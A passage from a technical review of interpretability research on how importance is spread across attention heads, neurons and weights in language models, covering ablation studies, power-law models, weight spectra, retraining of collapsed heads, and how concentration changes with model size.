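Tigges and colleagues also found that heads exchanged roles. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but other heads continued copying them. The models still completed names by the same method. The heads responsible for the last step explained more than 70 percent of performance at every checkpoint tested after the circuit formed. These results show which components matter and how many a circuit needs, but not how importance is distributed among them.

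*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads by how much ablating them changed the probability of the right token. Many of the top heads, especially at early checkpoints, were attention sinks, which attend mainly to the first token. Others were still turning into sinks, so the analysis excluded every head whose attention to the first token increased at all positions between two checkpoints. Without this exclusion, a growing upper tail of ablation scores could partly reflect sinks forming rather than the model learning the task.

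### Frequent words and frequent skills

One explanation for uneven importance is that the training data are uneven. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the $r$-th most common word occurs with frequency proportional to $1/r$. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues extended this idea from words to skills in their quantization model of neural scaling. It treats a network's ability as a collection of separate skills, some used far more often than others, and predicts that the network learns the most frequently used skills first.

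Tigges and colleagues see their results as evidence for this model. Most Pythia models, regardless of size, developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens and name-copying heads after 2 to 8 billion. They all trained on the same data, so each skill would have come up equally often in every model's training. But this evidence only covers when a model learns a skill and doesn't show how important each component becomes.

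With two further assumptions, the quantization model would produce a power law in component importance. Suppose that each skill has its own component, and that using a skill always lowers the loss by the same amount $b$. If the model uses skill $k$ in a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, the average ablation score of its component is

$$\Delta_k = p_k\, b \propto k^{-\kappa}$$

If the frequencies with which a model uses its skills follow a power law, the average importance scores of its components do too. The component for a rare skill still matters just as much as any other when the model uses that skill.

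The assumption that each skill has one component is the weak point. Suppose a skill used 1,000 times has 100 neurons that contribute equally, and a skill used 10 times has one neuron. Every neuron then has the same average importance, even though one skill is used 100 times as often as the other. Uneven data could therefore produce anything from a power law to an even distribution of importance, depending on how training allocates neurons to skills.

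The rare-token results also suggest that token frequency alone doesn't explain the uneven scores. If it did, scoring neurons only on rare tokens should make the distribution more even. Liu and colleagues found very uneven scores for rare tokens, with an extra rise at the top that they did not find for common ones. Rare tokens also differ in frequency, however, so a better test would give each distinct token equal weight in the average.

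### Do early leads grow?

Another explanation is that small accidental differences grow during training. A component that already helps a little may receive larger updates, so that it helps more and receives still larger updates.

A toy model shows when this would happen. Suppose that two components can both supply the same missing quantity, such as an increase in one logit. Each contributes a product of $m$ weights, all of size $u_i$, so its contribution is $c_i = u_i^m$. Under gradient descent, each weight grows in proportion to the product of the others:

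$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = e\,u_i^{\,m-1}$$

where $e$ is the remaining error, which is the same for both components. The table shows what happens if the weights start at 0.10 in one component and 0.09 in the other, and training continues until the two contributions add up to 1.

| Training rule | Split at the start | Split at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, two weights | 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 |
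| Gradient descent, three weights | 58 / 42 | 90 / 10 |
| Equal-sized steps, three weights | 58 / 42 | 51 / 49 |

When each contribution depends on two weights, the contributions grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays constant. When each depends on three, the larger contribution grows at a faster percentage rate and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. A neuron's contribution depends on an input weight and an output weight, whereas a head's also depends on its attention pattern, so early differences might grow more among heads than among neurons.

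The bottom row of the table matters because developers usually train transformers with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, which makes the updates closer to equal. If they were exactly equal, an early lead would shrink. Real training lies between these extremes, so we can't assume that early leads grow.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) ablated each head of a small transformer with four layers of four heads. Before the model suddenly improved at its task, no head mattered much. During the improvement, removing the leading head raised the loss by 1.41, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 for the other heads in the same layer. Afterward, removing any one of the four raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7. The leading head's early advantage didn't grow in relative terms, although the differences between layers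 were large. These scores come from zero ablation, which may exaggerate the effects.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in one layer of Pythia-14M in a study of how models resolve ambiguous words. By the last checkpoints, removing one of them changed the layer's representations almost as much as removing both, as we would expect if that head had come to produce most of the pair's effect. In Pythia-1b, by contrast, the components that mattered most for verb agreement early in training were later overtaken by others.

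Even if early leads do grow, the result need not be a power law. If components grow exponentially for the same length of time, at rates that follow a bell curve, their contributions have a lognormal distribution. A power law appears if they all grow at the same rate $g$ but stop at random times, with a constant chance $\lambda$ of stopping per unit of time:

$$P(X \ge x) = x^{-\lambda/g}$$

Here $X$ is a component's final contribution divided by its initial one. Researchers would need to measure both how fast each component grows and when it stops to distinguish these possibilities.

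### Heavy tails in the weights

A third line of research looks for heavy tails in the weight matrices. Researchers usually study the spectrum of a matrix $W$, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. For a large matrix of independent Gaussian weights, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Martin and Mahoney found that the largest eigenvalues in many trained networks extend far beyond this range and roughly follow a power law. According to their theory, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, training builds up correlations between the weights, and these correlations help the network perform well on new data.

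This is a claim about directions, not about neurons. If each row of $W$ is one neuron's weight vector, multiplying $W$ by a rotation $R$ mixes the neurons but leaves the spectrum unchanged:

$$(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W$$

A weight matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even if its neurons' weight vectors all have the same length, because the spectrum doesn't determine those lengths. For example, one pair of neurons might have the weight vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), and another pair (3, 1) and (1, 3). If W is the matrix whose rows are a pair's weight vectors, WᵀW has eigenvalues of 16 and 4 for both pairs. But one vector in the first pair is twice as long as the other, while the vectors in the second pair have the same length. A neuron's importance also depends on its activations and on how its output affects the prediction, neither of which can be read from the spectrum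 of one matrix.

The same limitation applies to the heavier-tailed spectra that Liu and colleagues observed in rare-token neurons after the early part of training, because these neurons also point in more similar directions than random ones. In Pythia-410M, the average cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.133 among neurons that suppress rare tokens and 0.054 among random ones. In groups of 50 neurons with equally long weight vectors, these similarities alone would make the largest eigenvalue at least 7.5 times the average for the suppressing neurons and at least 3.6 times for the random ones. Some of the difference in the spectra may therefore reflect shared directions rather than a few dominant neurons.

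Recent tests also leave the shape of the spectrum uncertain. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* tracked the attention matrices of small translation models for up to 205 passes through the data. In the first layer's value matrix, which produces the vectors that the heads copy, a power law fitted the largest eigenvalues better than an exponential throughout training, and the fit became stable after about 50 passes. This result supports a heavy tail but can't rule out a lognormal, because the paper tested only the exponential as an alternative and the matrix has at most 400 eigenvalues.

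The sizes of individual weights give a different picture. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, fitted the Weibull distribution to weight matrices from 12 models:

$$P(|w| \ge x) = e^{-(x/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the scale and $k$ sets the shape. A $k$ of 1 gives an exponential distribution, and a $k$ below 1 gives a heavy-tailed one. Ding left out the largest and smallest tenth of the weights in each matrix. Random Gaussian weights give a $k$ of about 1.20 with the same procedure.

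After training, the median $k$ for MLP weights was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model, almost the same as for random weights. Yet the MLP matrices had changed a great deal in the five Pythia models, for which the initial weights are available. Neurons can therefore acquire very different roles while the distribution of most weight sizes stays almost the same.

The query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, changed more. Their median $k$ was between 0.76 and 0.99 in two OLMo models and between 1.10 and 1.16 in five models where several heads share the same keys. Sharing keys may limit how much the heads can specialize, but the models also differ in other ways. The Weibull distribution fitted most kinds of matrix better than a lognormal or gamma distribution, although the comparison was less decisive for query and key weights that heads don't share. Because the fit excludes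 the largest weights, even a $k$ below 1 doesn't show that the tail is heavy.

Ding examined the largest weights separately and found isolated outliers in all eight models with suitable data. In Pythia-70m, the largest weight was 9.8 times the 99th percentile by step 5,000 and 14.3 times by the end of training. For a million Gaussian weights, the ratio would be about 2. In these MLP and attention-output matrices, training left the shape of the main distribution almost unchanged while a few weights grew far beyond it. This pattern is more like the gap between massive and ordinary activations than like a single power law.

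### Would another training run produce the same heads?

If a model needs uneven importance to work well, unevenness should appear in every similar model, even if different components become important. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of heads appear each time a model is trained. They trained 26 small architectures with two to twelve layers, most with 50 random seeds and the largest with five. They matched each head to the one with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of a copy trained from a different seed.

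Heads in the middle layers were the least reproducible. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. These figures may overstate reproducibility, because each head was compared with all eight heads in the matching layer and only the best match counted. Training with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made heads in the deeper models more reproducible with little effect on perplexity. Models can therefore perform about equally well with different sets of heads.

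Bali and colleagues also compared each head's reproducibility with the effect of ablating it. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in later layers, where the less reproducible heads were somewhat more important. The study doesn't show whether the distribution of importance is itself reproducible. Testing this would require sorting the ablation scores in each copy and comparing the resulting curves.

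In all ten copies of Pythia-410m, a small set of heads carried the information needed for verb agreement, and often a single head passed the 50 percent threshold on both of the measures used for neurons. Unevenness on this task therefore seems to be a regular result of this training setup, while chance influences which heads become important. But all ten copies had the same architecture and training method, so they can't show whether a different setup would produce a more even model that works equally well.

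### Retraining collapsed heads in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, tried to repair collapsed heads after training. In four models from the BLOOM family, between 31 and 44 percent of heads directed most of their attention to the first token. Schallon classed 242 of BLOOM-1b7's 384 heads as healthy. Most heads gave the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80 percent of it.

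The repair had four steps:

1. Give the collapsed heads new random query, key and value weights.
2. Set their output weights to zero so that they initially add nothing to the residual stream.
3. Freeze the rest of the model.
4. Train the reset heads on a small collection of text.

After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads counted as healthy. Training the collapsed heads without resetting them recovered none, even after 15 passes through the data. This suggests that ordinary training can leave a head collapsed even though the head could learn another attention pattern.

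It is much less clear whether the repair improved the model. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) of the original model and of versions repaired with two different training texts. C4 is a large collection of web pages.

| Test text | Original | Repaired with selected texts | Repaired with C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve varied prompts | 21.45 | 28.76 | 29.59 |
| C4 web text | 32.42 | 74.11 | 29.30 |

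The model repaired with C4 improved on C4 but did worse on the varied prompts. The other version did worse on both, although its perplexity on its own training text fell from 16.99 to 15.10. Further training on almost any text improves predictions for similar text, so these gains may not come from the revived heads. Training the same number of weights without resetting any heads would give a fair comparison, but Schallon reports no perplexity for such a model.

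In another experiment, Schallon also reset 14 healthy heads. Perplexity on the training text fell to 12.70 after 42 steps, then rose above its original value after about one pass through the data. Schallon interprets the temporary gain as evidence that the original attention patterns were not the best possible, but this experiment lacks the same comparison.

The repair also doesn't show that importance became more even. Schallon counted a head as recovered when it stopped attending mainly to the first token, not when removing it began to harm the model. Ablating every head before and after the repair would show whether the recovered heads had become important.

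The position of the collapsed heads suggests that architecture influences which heads become inactive. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant tokens by a different amount for each head. In all four models, the collapsed heads were mostly in the upper half of the numbering. The paper's own figures show that these heads have the weakest distance penalties, although Schallon attributes the pattern to steep ones. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 0.39 for the last head in a layer of BLOOM-1b7 and 70.71 for the first. A more plausible explanation is that only heads with weak penalties can easily attend to the first token from far away. ALiBi therefore makes the heads in a layer differ before training begins, and these differences may cause some of the later unevenness.

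## Does importance become more concentrated in larger models?

By most available measures, larger models rely on the same number of important components as smaller ones, or somewhat more, but these make up a smaller share of the model. Nobody has established whether the tail of the distribution also becomes heavier. The main comparisons stop at about 7 billion parameters, and few of them vary only model size.

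### Number, share and exponent

A claim that importance is more concentrated in larger models may refer to the number of important components, their share of all components, or the exponent of the tail. Suppose ten heads account for most of the importance both in a model with 144 heads and in one with 1,024. The number is the same, but the share falls from 7 percent to 1 percent. If the share stays the same instead, the number rises from 10 to 71. Someone tracing a circuit by hand cares mainly about the number, and someone deciding how much of a model to prune cares about the share.

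*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated whole attention and MLP layers in six models and measured how much this impaired identification of the person or thing performing the action in a sentence. The number of layers that accounted for 80 percent of the total effect rose from 2.3 of 4 in a model with 0.4 million parameters to 21.3 of 48 in one with 355 million. The paper presents this as a shift from concentrated to distributed organization and reports a "concentration ratio" that falls from 58 to 44 percent. But this ratio is the share of layers needed to reach 80 percent of the effect, so its fall means that importance became more concentrated relative to the number of layers.

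Neither the number nor the share determines the exponent. The table shows how many components hold 90 percent of the total importance if scores follow an exact power law with the same exponent $\alpha$ at both model sizes.

| Exponent | 144 components | 14,400 components |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 6 (4.2%) | 6 (0.04%) |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 83 (58%) | 5,218 (36%) |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 119 (83%) | 11,680 (81%) |

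The number stays at six and the share falls a hundredfold when $\alpha$ is 1.5, whereas the number grows almost a hundredfold and the share barely changes when $\alpha$ is 3. So a falling share is not evidence that the tail has become heavier.

### Twelve models from other developers

Oskin first studied one model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, then applied the same counts to twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Three of the twelve are from the Qwen2.5 family, so comparing those three avoids many of the differences between developers. The percentages in the table are shares of all neurons and attention channels.

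| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 138,240 | 293,888 | 630,784 |
| 90% of the net total | 71 (0.051%) | 132 (0.045%) | 191 (0.030%) |
| 90% of the absolute total | 55,140 (40%) | 115,729 (39%) | 210,394 (33%) |
| Reached by tracing inputs back | 2,406 (1.7%) | 4,076 (1.4%) | 8,602 (1.4%) |
| Removals that change the prediction | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Smallest sufficient set found | 4 | 3 | 2 |

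From the smallest model to the largest, the number of components grows 4.6-fold, but the number that makes up 90 percent of the net total grows only 2.7-fold. By this net count, importance appears more concentrated in larger models. The trend is weaker for the absolute count. As a share of all components, it is nearly the same in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models and is 39 percent in both Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. We would expect a constant share if the distribution of absolute contributions kept the same shape and had a finite mean, although two differently shaped distributions could also give the same share.

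Across all twelve models, the traced-back set contains 1.1 to 3.4 percent of components, and this share shows no sign of growing with model size. It is 2.1 percent in GPT-2 and 1.9 percent in Mistral-7B. Removing the whole set changed at least 97 percent of predictions in every model, while removing a random set of the same size changed at most 7 percent.

The median size of the smallest sufficient set ranges from 16 components in OPT-125M to two in several models, including both of those with 7 billion parameters. These medians may overstate concentration in larger models because they exclude predictions for which the search found no set, and such failures were more common in some of the larger models. The search found a set for 131 of 150 predictions in GPT-2 and for 32 of 60 in Qwen2.5-7B. Larger models also have more pairs of components (about 190 times as many in Qwen2.5-7B as in GPT-2),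 which makes it easier to find a pair that happens to produce the right token.

A comparison that doesn't rely on the search gives the trend some support. In the successful cases, the two largest contributors alone produced the right token 22 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, while the six largest did so 1 percent of the time in GPT-2. But the corresponding figures for two 1B models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, are 2 percent and 22 percent, so the rate varies as much among models of one size as between sizes.

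The net count varies in the same way. Reaching 90 percent of the net total takes 76 components in OLMo-2-1B and 208 in Gemma-3-1B, a difference as large as the one between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models.

### The same function at every size

Larger models make different predictions from smaller ones, so a change in concentration may reflect a change in what the model is doing. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) avoided this problem by studying the same simple function in every model: bigram prediction, which predicts the next token from the current token alone, using how often each pair occurs in text. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could reproduce these predictions with all other weights set to zero.

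They fitted learned gates, as Nam and colleagues did for heads, but with one gate for each weight, and minimized

$$\text{CrossEntropy}\big(P,\ \text{MaskedModel}_M\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert M \rVert_1}{|M|}$$

Here $P$ is the bigram distribution, $M$ is the set of all gates, and $|M|$ is the number of gates. The left-hand term measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the bigram predictions, and the other term pushes the gates toward zero. During training, the procedure gradually forces each gate to 0 or 1. The token embeddings and normalization parameters are never masked.

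In four Pythia models and three sizes of GPT-2, the match to a bigram model stopped improving at about 10 million active weights. That is about 12 percent of the weights outside the embeddings in GPT-2 small, and a little over 1 percent in Pythia-1B. Even 0.17 percent of the weights in Pythia-1B gave a good match, with a correlation of 0.959 with the bigram model's token-by-token losses.

The bigram result is the clearest case in which the number of important weights stays constant as models grow, so their share of all weights falls. But it concerns individual weights, which are spread over many neurons and heads, so it doesn't show how many neurons or heads are important. Bigram prediction is also about the simplest thing a language model can do, and a larger model may need more weights for functions it performs better than a smaller model does.

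The search for a mask may also account for part of the result. Chang and Bergen found subnetworks that imitated bigrams fairly well even in randomly initialized models, particularly when they inserted trained embeddings. However, removing the subnetworks from the trained models made ordinary prediction much worse, so the trained models depend on these weights.

### A constant share of heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reported a roughly constant share of heads instead of a constant number. The score for head $h$ adds up how varied its output was over the course of training:

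$$I_h = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_{h,t} - 1,\ 0)\;\Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

$\text{PR}_{h,t}$ is the effective number of directions in which the head's output varies across test sequences at checkpoint $t$. Xu calls it a participation ratio but calculates it from an entropy, not with the formula given earlier for importance scores. If a head's output points in the same direction on every sequence, its PR is 1, which adds nothing to the head's score.

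When Xu sorted the heads by this score, the curve bent at rank 23 of 144 (16.0 percent) in Pythia-160M and at rank 70 of 384 (18.2 percent) in Pythia-410M. The two models are from the same family and were trained on the same text, which makes the comparison fairly clean, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, the curve bent at rank 30 of 144 (20.8 percent).

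Xu also claims that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialized work at every model size. Xu counted heads that matched one of six attention patterns, such as attending to the previous token, but checked only the top 30 heads in the two smaller models and the top 80 in Pythia-410M. That is 20.8 percent of the heads in each model. Most of the checked heads matched a pattern, so the result was bound to be a little below 20.8 percent. The three models also span only a 3.3-fold range of sizes, although the paper describes it as eightfold.

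Xu also used a second method without this preset limit, counting the heads whose attention followed the induction pattern more strongly than a noise level. Their share was 18.1 percent in Pythia-160M and 18.5 percent in Pythia-410M, but 25.8 percent in Pythia-1B and 4.7 percent in OLMo-1B. Xu concludes that the share stays constant only within a model family and over a limited range of sizes.

A high score also doesn't mean that a head is important for a particular task. In Pythia-410M, zeroing the six highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on repeated random sequences from 3.7 to 2.1 percent. Zeroing 11 heads chosen for their induction attention lowered accuracy to 0 percent, and only three of those 11 were among the 30 highest-scoring heads.

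The number of induction heads doesn't rise steadily with size either. Xu found 11 in Pythia-410M but three in Pythia-1B, using the same threshold. Pythia-1B has more parameters but only 128 heads, a third as many as Pythia-410M, so which model is larger depends on whether we count parameters or heads. The number of induction heads also depends on the threshold, and a looser one selects 11 in Pythia-1B.

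These accuracies are noisy. Pythia-1B started at 4 percent, and removing a random set of heads from the same layers once raised its accuracy to 36 percent.

### One head, or seven?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on name completion, repeated sequences and factual recall. According to the paper, circuits in Qwen2.5 concentrate in one or two attention heads, while those in Pythia spread across tens to hundreds. Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia doesn't.

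In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which it copies. In grouped-query attention, several query heads use the same keys and values:

$$\text{Attn}_i = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}, \qquad r = \frac{h}{n_{\text{kv}}}$$

A layer has $h$ query heads and $n_{\text{kv}}$ key-value heads, and $d$ is the width of a head. The floor brackets round $i/r$ down, so each run of $r$ query heads shares one key-value head. Sharing saves memory because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and four key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

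Venkatesh removed heads one after another and counted how many removals it took to do 80 percent of the possible damage. One version of the factual test used only facts that every model in the family got right, and another used all the facts that the model being tested got right.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
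| Name completion | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated sequences | Can't do task | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts shared by the family | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper's summary of "tens to hundreds" doesn't fit name completion, where breaking Pythia's circuit takes at most five removals. The entry for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts is uncertain because, according to the text, breaking this circuit took eight removals.

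More importantly, one removal disables a much larger share of a layer's attention heads in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia. According to Venkatesh's appendix, ablating a key-value head disables all the query heads that share it. The ranking of heads is consistent with this, since the five heads with the highest scores for name completion in each Qwen2.5 model all use the same key-value head. One removal therefore disables seven query heads in Qwen2.5-7B, a quarter of those in the layer. In the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, which have only two key-value heads per layer, it disables half. In Pythia-6.9B, it disables one head out of 32.

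Much of the difference between Qwen2.5 and Pythia disappears if we count query heads. Name completion takes six or seven heads in Qwen2.5, compared with two to five in Pythia. Repeated sequences could take as many as 14, 36 and 42 in the three Qwen2.5 models if every removal affected a different group, compared with 22 and 28 in Pythia. Factual recall still shows a large difference in most cases, but Pythia-6.9B takes only four removals for the facts it can recall.

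All the query heads in a group copy from the same values, which is a reason to treat their key-value head as a single component. But each query head has its own attention pattern and its own effect on the residual stream, so a fairer test would ablate the outputs of single query heads in Qwen2.5, or remove Pythia's heads in groups of the same size.

The decisive group in the two larger Qwen2.5 models may not be specific to these tasks either. It is in the first layer, and the same group ranks highest for both names and facts. All later layers depend on the first one, so removing half or a quarter of its attention may damage almost any prediction. Venkatesh compared this with removing a random head from a middle layer, but that comparison can't rule out general damage. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would be a better check.

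Within Pythia, where each removal is always one head, the number of removals needed shows no consistent trend with model size. The largest model needs 93 removals for the shared facts but only four for the full set of facts it knows, a set Venkatesh describes as harder. The choice of facts therefore changes its result more than 20-fold, while the three Pythia models differ less than threefold on the shared facts.

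### Where the results conflict

The table summarizes how each measure changes as models grow.

| Study and measure | What it counts | Sizes | Number | Share | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin, 90% of the net total | Neurons and attention channels | 124M–7B | Tends to rise, 31 to 330 | Falls | Method, minimum probability |
| Oskin, traced-back set | Neurons and attention channels | 124M–7B | Tends to rise, 700 to 11,114 | 1.1–3.4%, no growth | Method, minimum probability |
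| Oskin, sufficient set | Neurons and attention channels | 124M–7B | 2 to 16, lowest in the largest models | Falls | Method, minimum probability |
| Chang and Bergen, bigrams | Weights | 70M–1B | About 10 million | Falls | The function performed |
| Xu, elbow in Pythia | Heads | 160M–410M | Rises, 23 to 70 | 16–18% | Model family, training text |
| Venkatesh, shared facts in Pythia | Heads | 160M–6.9B | 135, 50, 93 | 94%, 13%, 9% | Model family, facts |

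Most of these results are compatible. Chang and Bergen measured one function, while Xu's score rises for any head whose output varies with the text, whatever the head's function. If a larger model used the same number of weights for each function but learned more functions, each circuit would make up a smaller share of the model, while the share of specialized heads could stay the same.

The main conflict is over whether grouped-query attention concentrates importance. Oskin tested the same three Qwen2.5 models as Venkatesh, and importance isn't especially concentrated in them. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 71 components to reach 90 percent of the net total, compared with 31 for OPT-125M and 81 for GPT-2, which both use standard attention. These counts include neurons and cover general text, so they don't refute Venkatesh's results for heads on three tasks, but they make it doubtful that grouped-query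 attention concentrates importance in general.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 were also trained on different text with different tokenizers, and Venkatesh gave them differently worded factual prompts. These differences could explain part of the results. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

Even models of the same size can perform a task in different ways. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), name completion depended mainly on heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia-1B, and on heads that attend to the wrong name in OLMo-1B. Removing the previous-token heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 82 points and raised OLMo's by 6. Someone comparing a small Pythia model with a larger OLMo model could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

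Pooling models can create a relationship that doesn't hold within them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared the size of circuits with the share of their connections that recurred across conditions. The correlation was 0.96 when five models were pooled but averaged 0.01 within individual models. The paper concludes that five models are too few to separate the effect of size from those of layout, performance and redundancy.

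Differences in confidence also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Oskin found that more confident predictions depend on fewer components. Requiring a probability of at least 0.3 excludes the least confident predictions, but a larger model may still have more predictions close to 1. Its median component count would then be lower even if, at the same confidence, it used as many components as a smaller model. Matching predictions by probability would remove this effect.

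A difference in the amount of training could also be mistaken for an effect of model size. In Pythia-1B, for example, a bigram subnetwork of 500,000 weights had a correlation of 0.949 with the bigram model at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end of training. Ablation counts also depend on self-repair, which Gupta and colleagues found to be less complete in a 12-billion-parameter model than in a 410-million-parameter one.

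### Tail exponents at different sizes

None of these studies compares fitted tail exponents of component importance across model sizes. Liu and colleagues come closest, finding the same three groups of neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. But rank plots with similar shapes can have different slopes, and they give a single exponent for common tokens, not one for each size.

With that exponent, the top ten neurons would account for most of the total importance whether the layer had 3,000 neurons or 30,000. The number of important neurons could therefore stay constant as layers grow without any change in the tail.

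Comparing exponents would take many scores. Suppose two models each have 100 scores in the tail and an $\alpha$ near 2.5. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a difference of less than about 0.4 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 scores in each tail, a difference of about 0.13 would be detectable. The models have enough neurons for this, but most have too few attention heads.

Exponents fitted to weight matrices don't show whether importance becomes more concentrated in larger models, because they describe directions in the weights and not the importance of components. The evidence for a power law in the weights is also weak. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) compared how well different distributions fit the largest eigenvalues in several models, including GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B. The tests rarely favored a power law, and most were inconclusive.

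*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law for how the number of "Rosetta neurons" grows with model size, not for how importance is distributed among neurons. A Rosetta neuron is one whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model. In language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With 50 times as many neurons, a model would have 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall to between 14 and 31 percent of its earlier value.

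A neuron that recurs in several models isn't necessarily important, and Dravid and colleagues did not rank neurons by importance. They explain the growth by assuming that the importance of features (the properties of text that a network represents) follows a power law, so their explanation isn't evidence that the importance of neurons follows one too.

The largest models in these comparisons of importance itself have about 7 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues searched for components that can break a model in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the number of components needed didn't change steadily with size.
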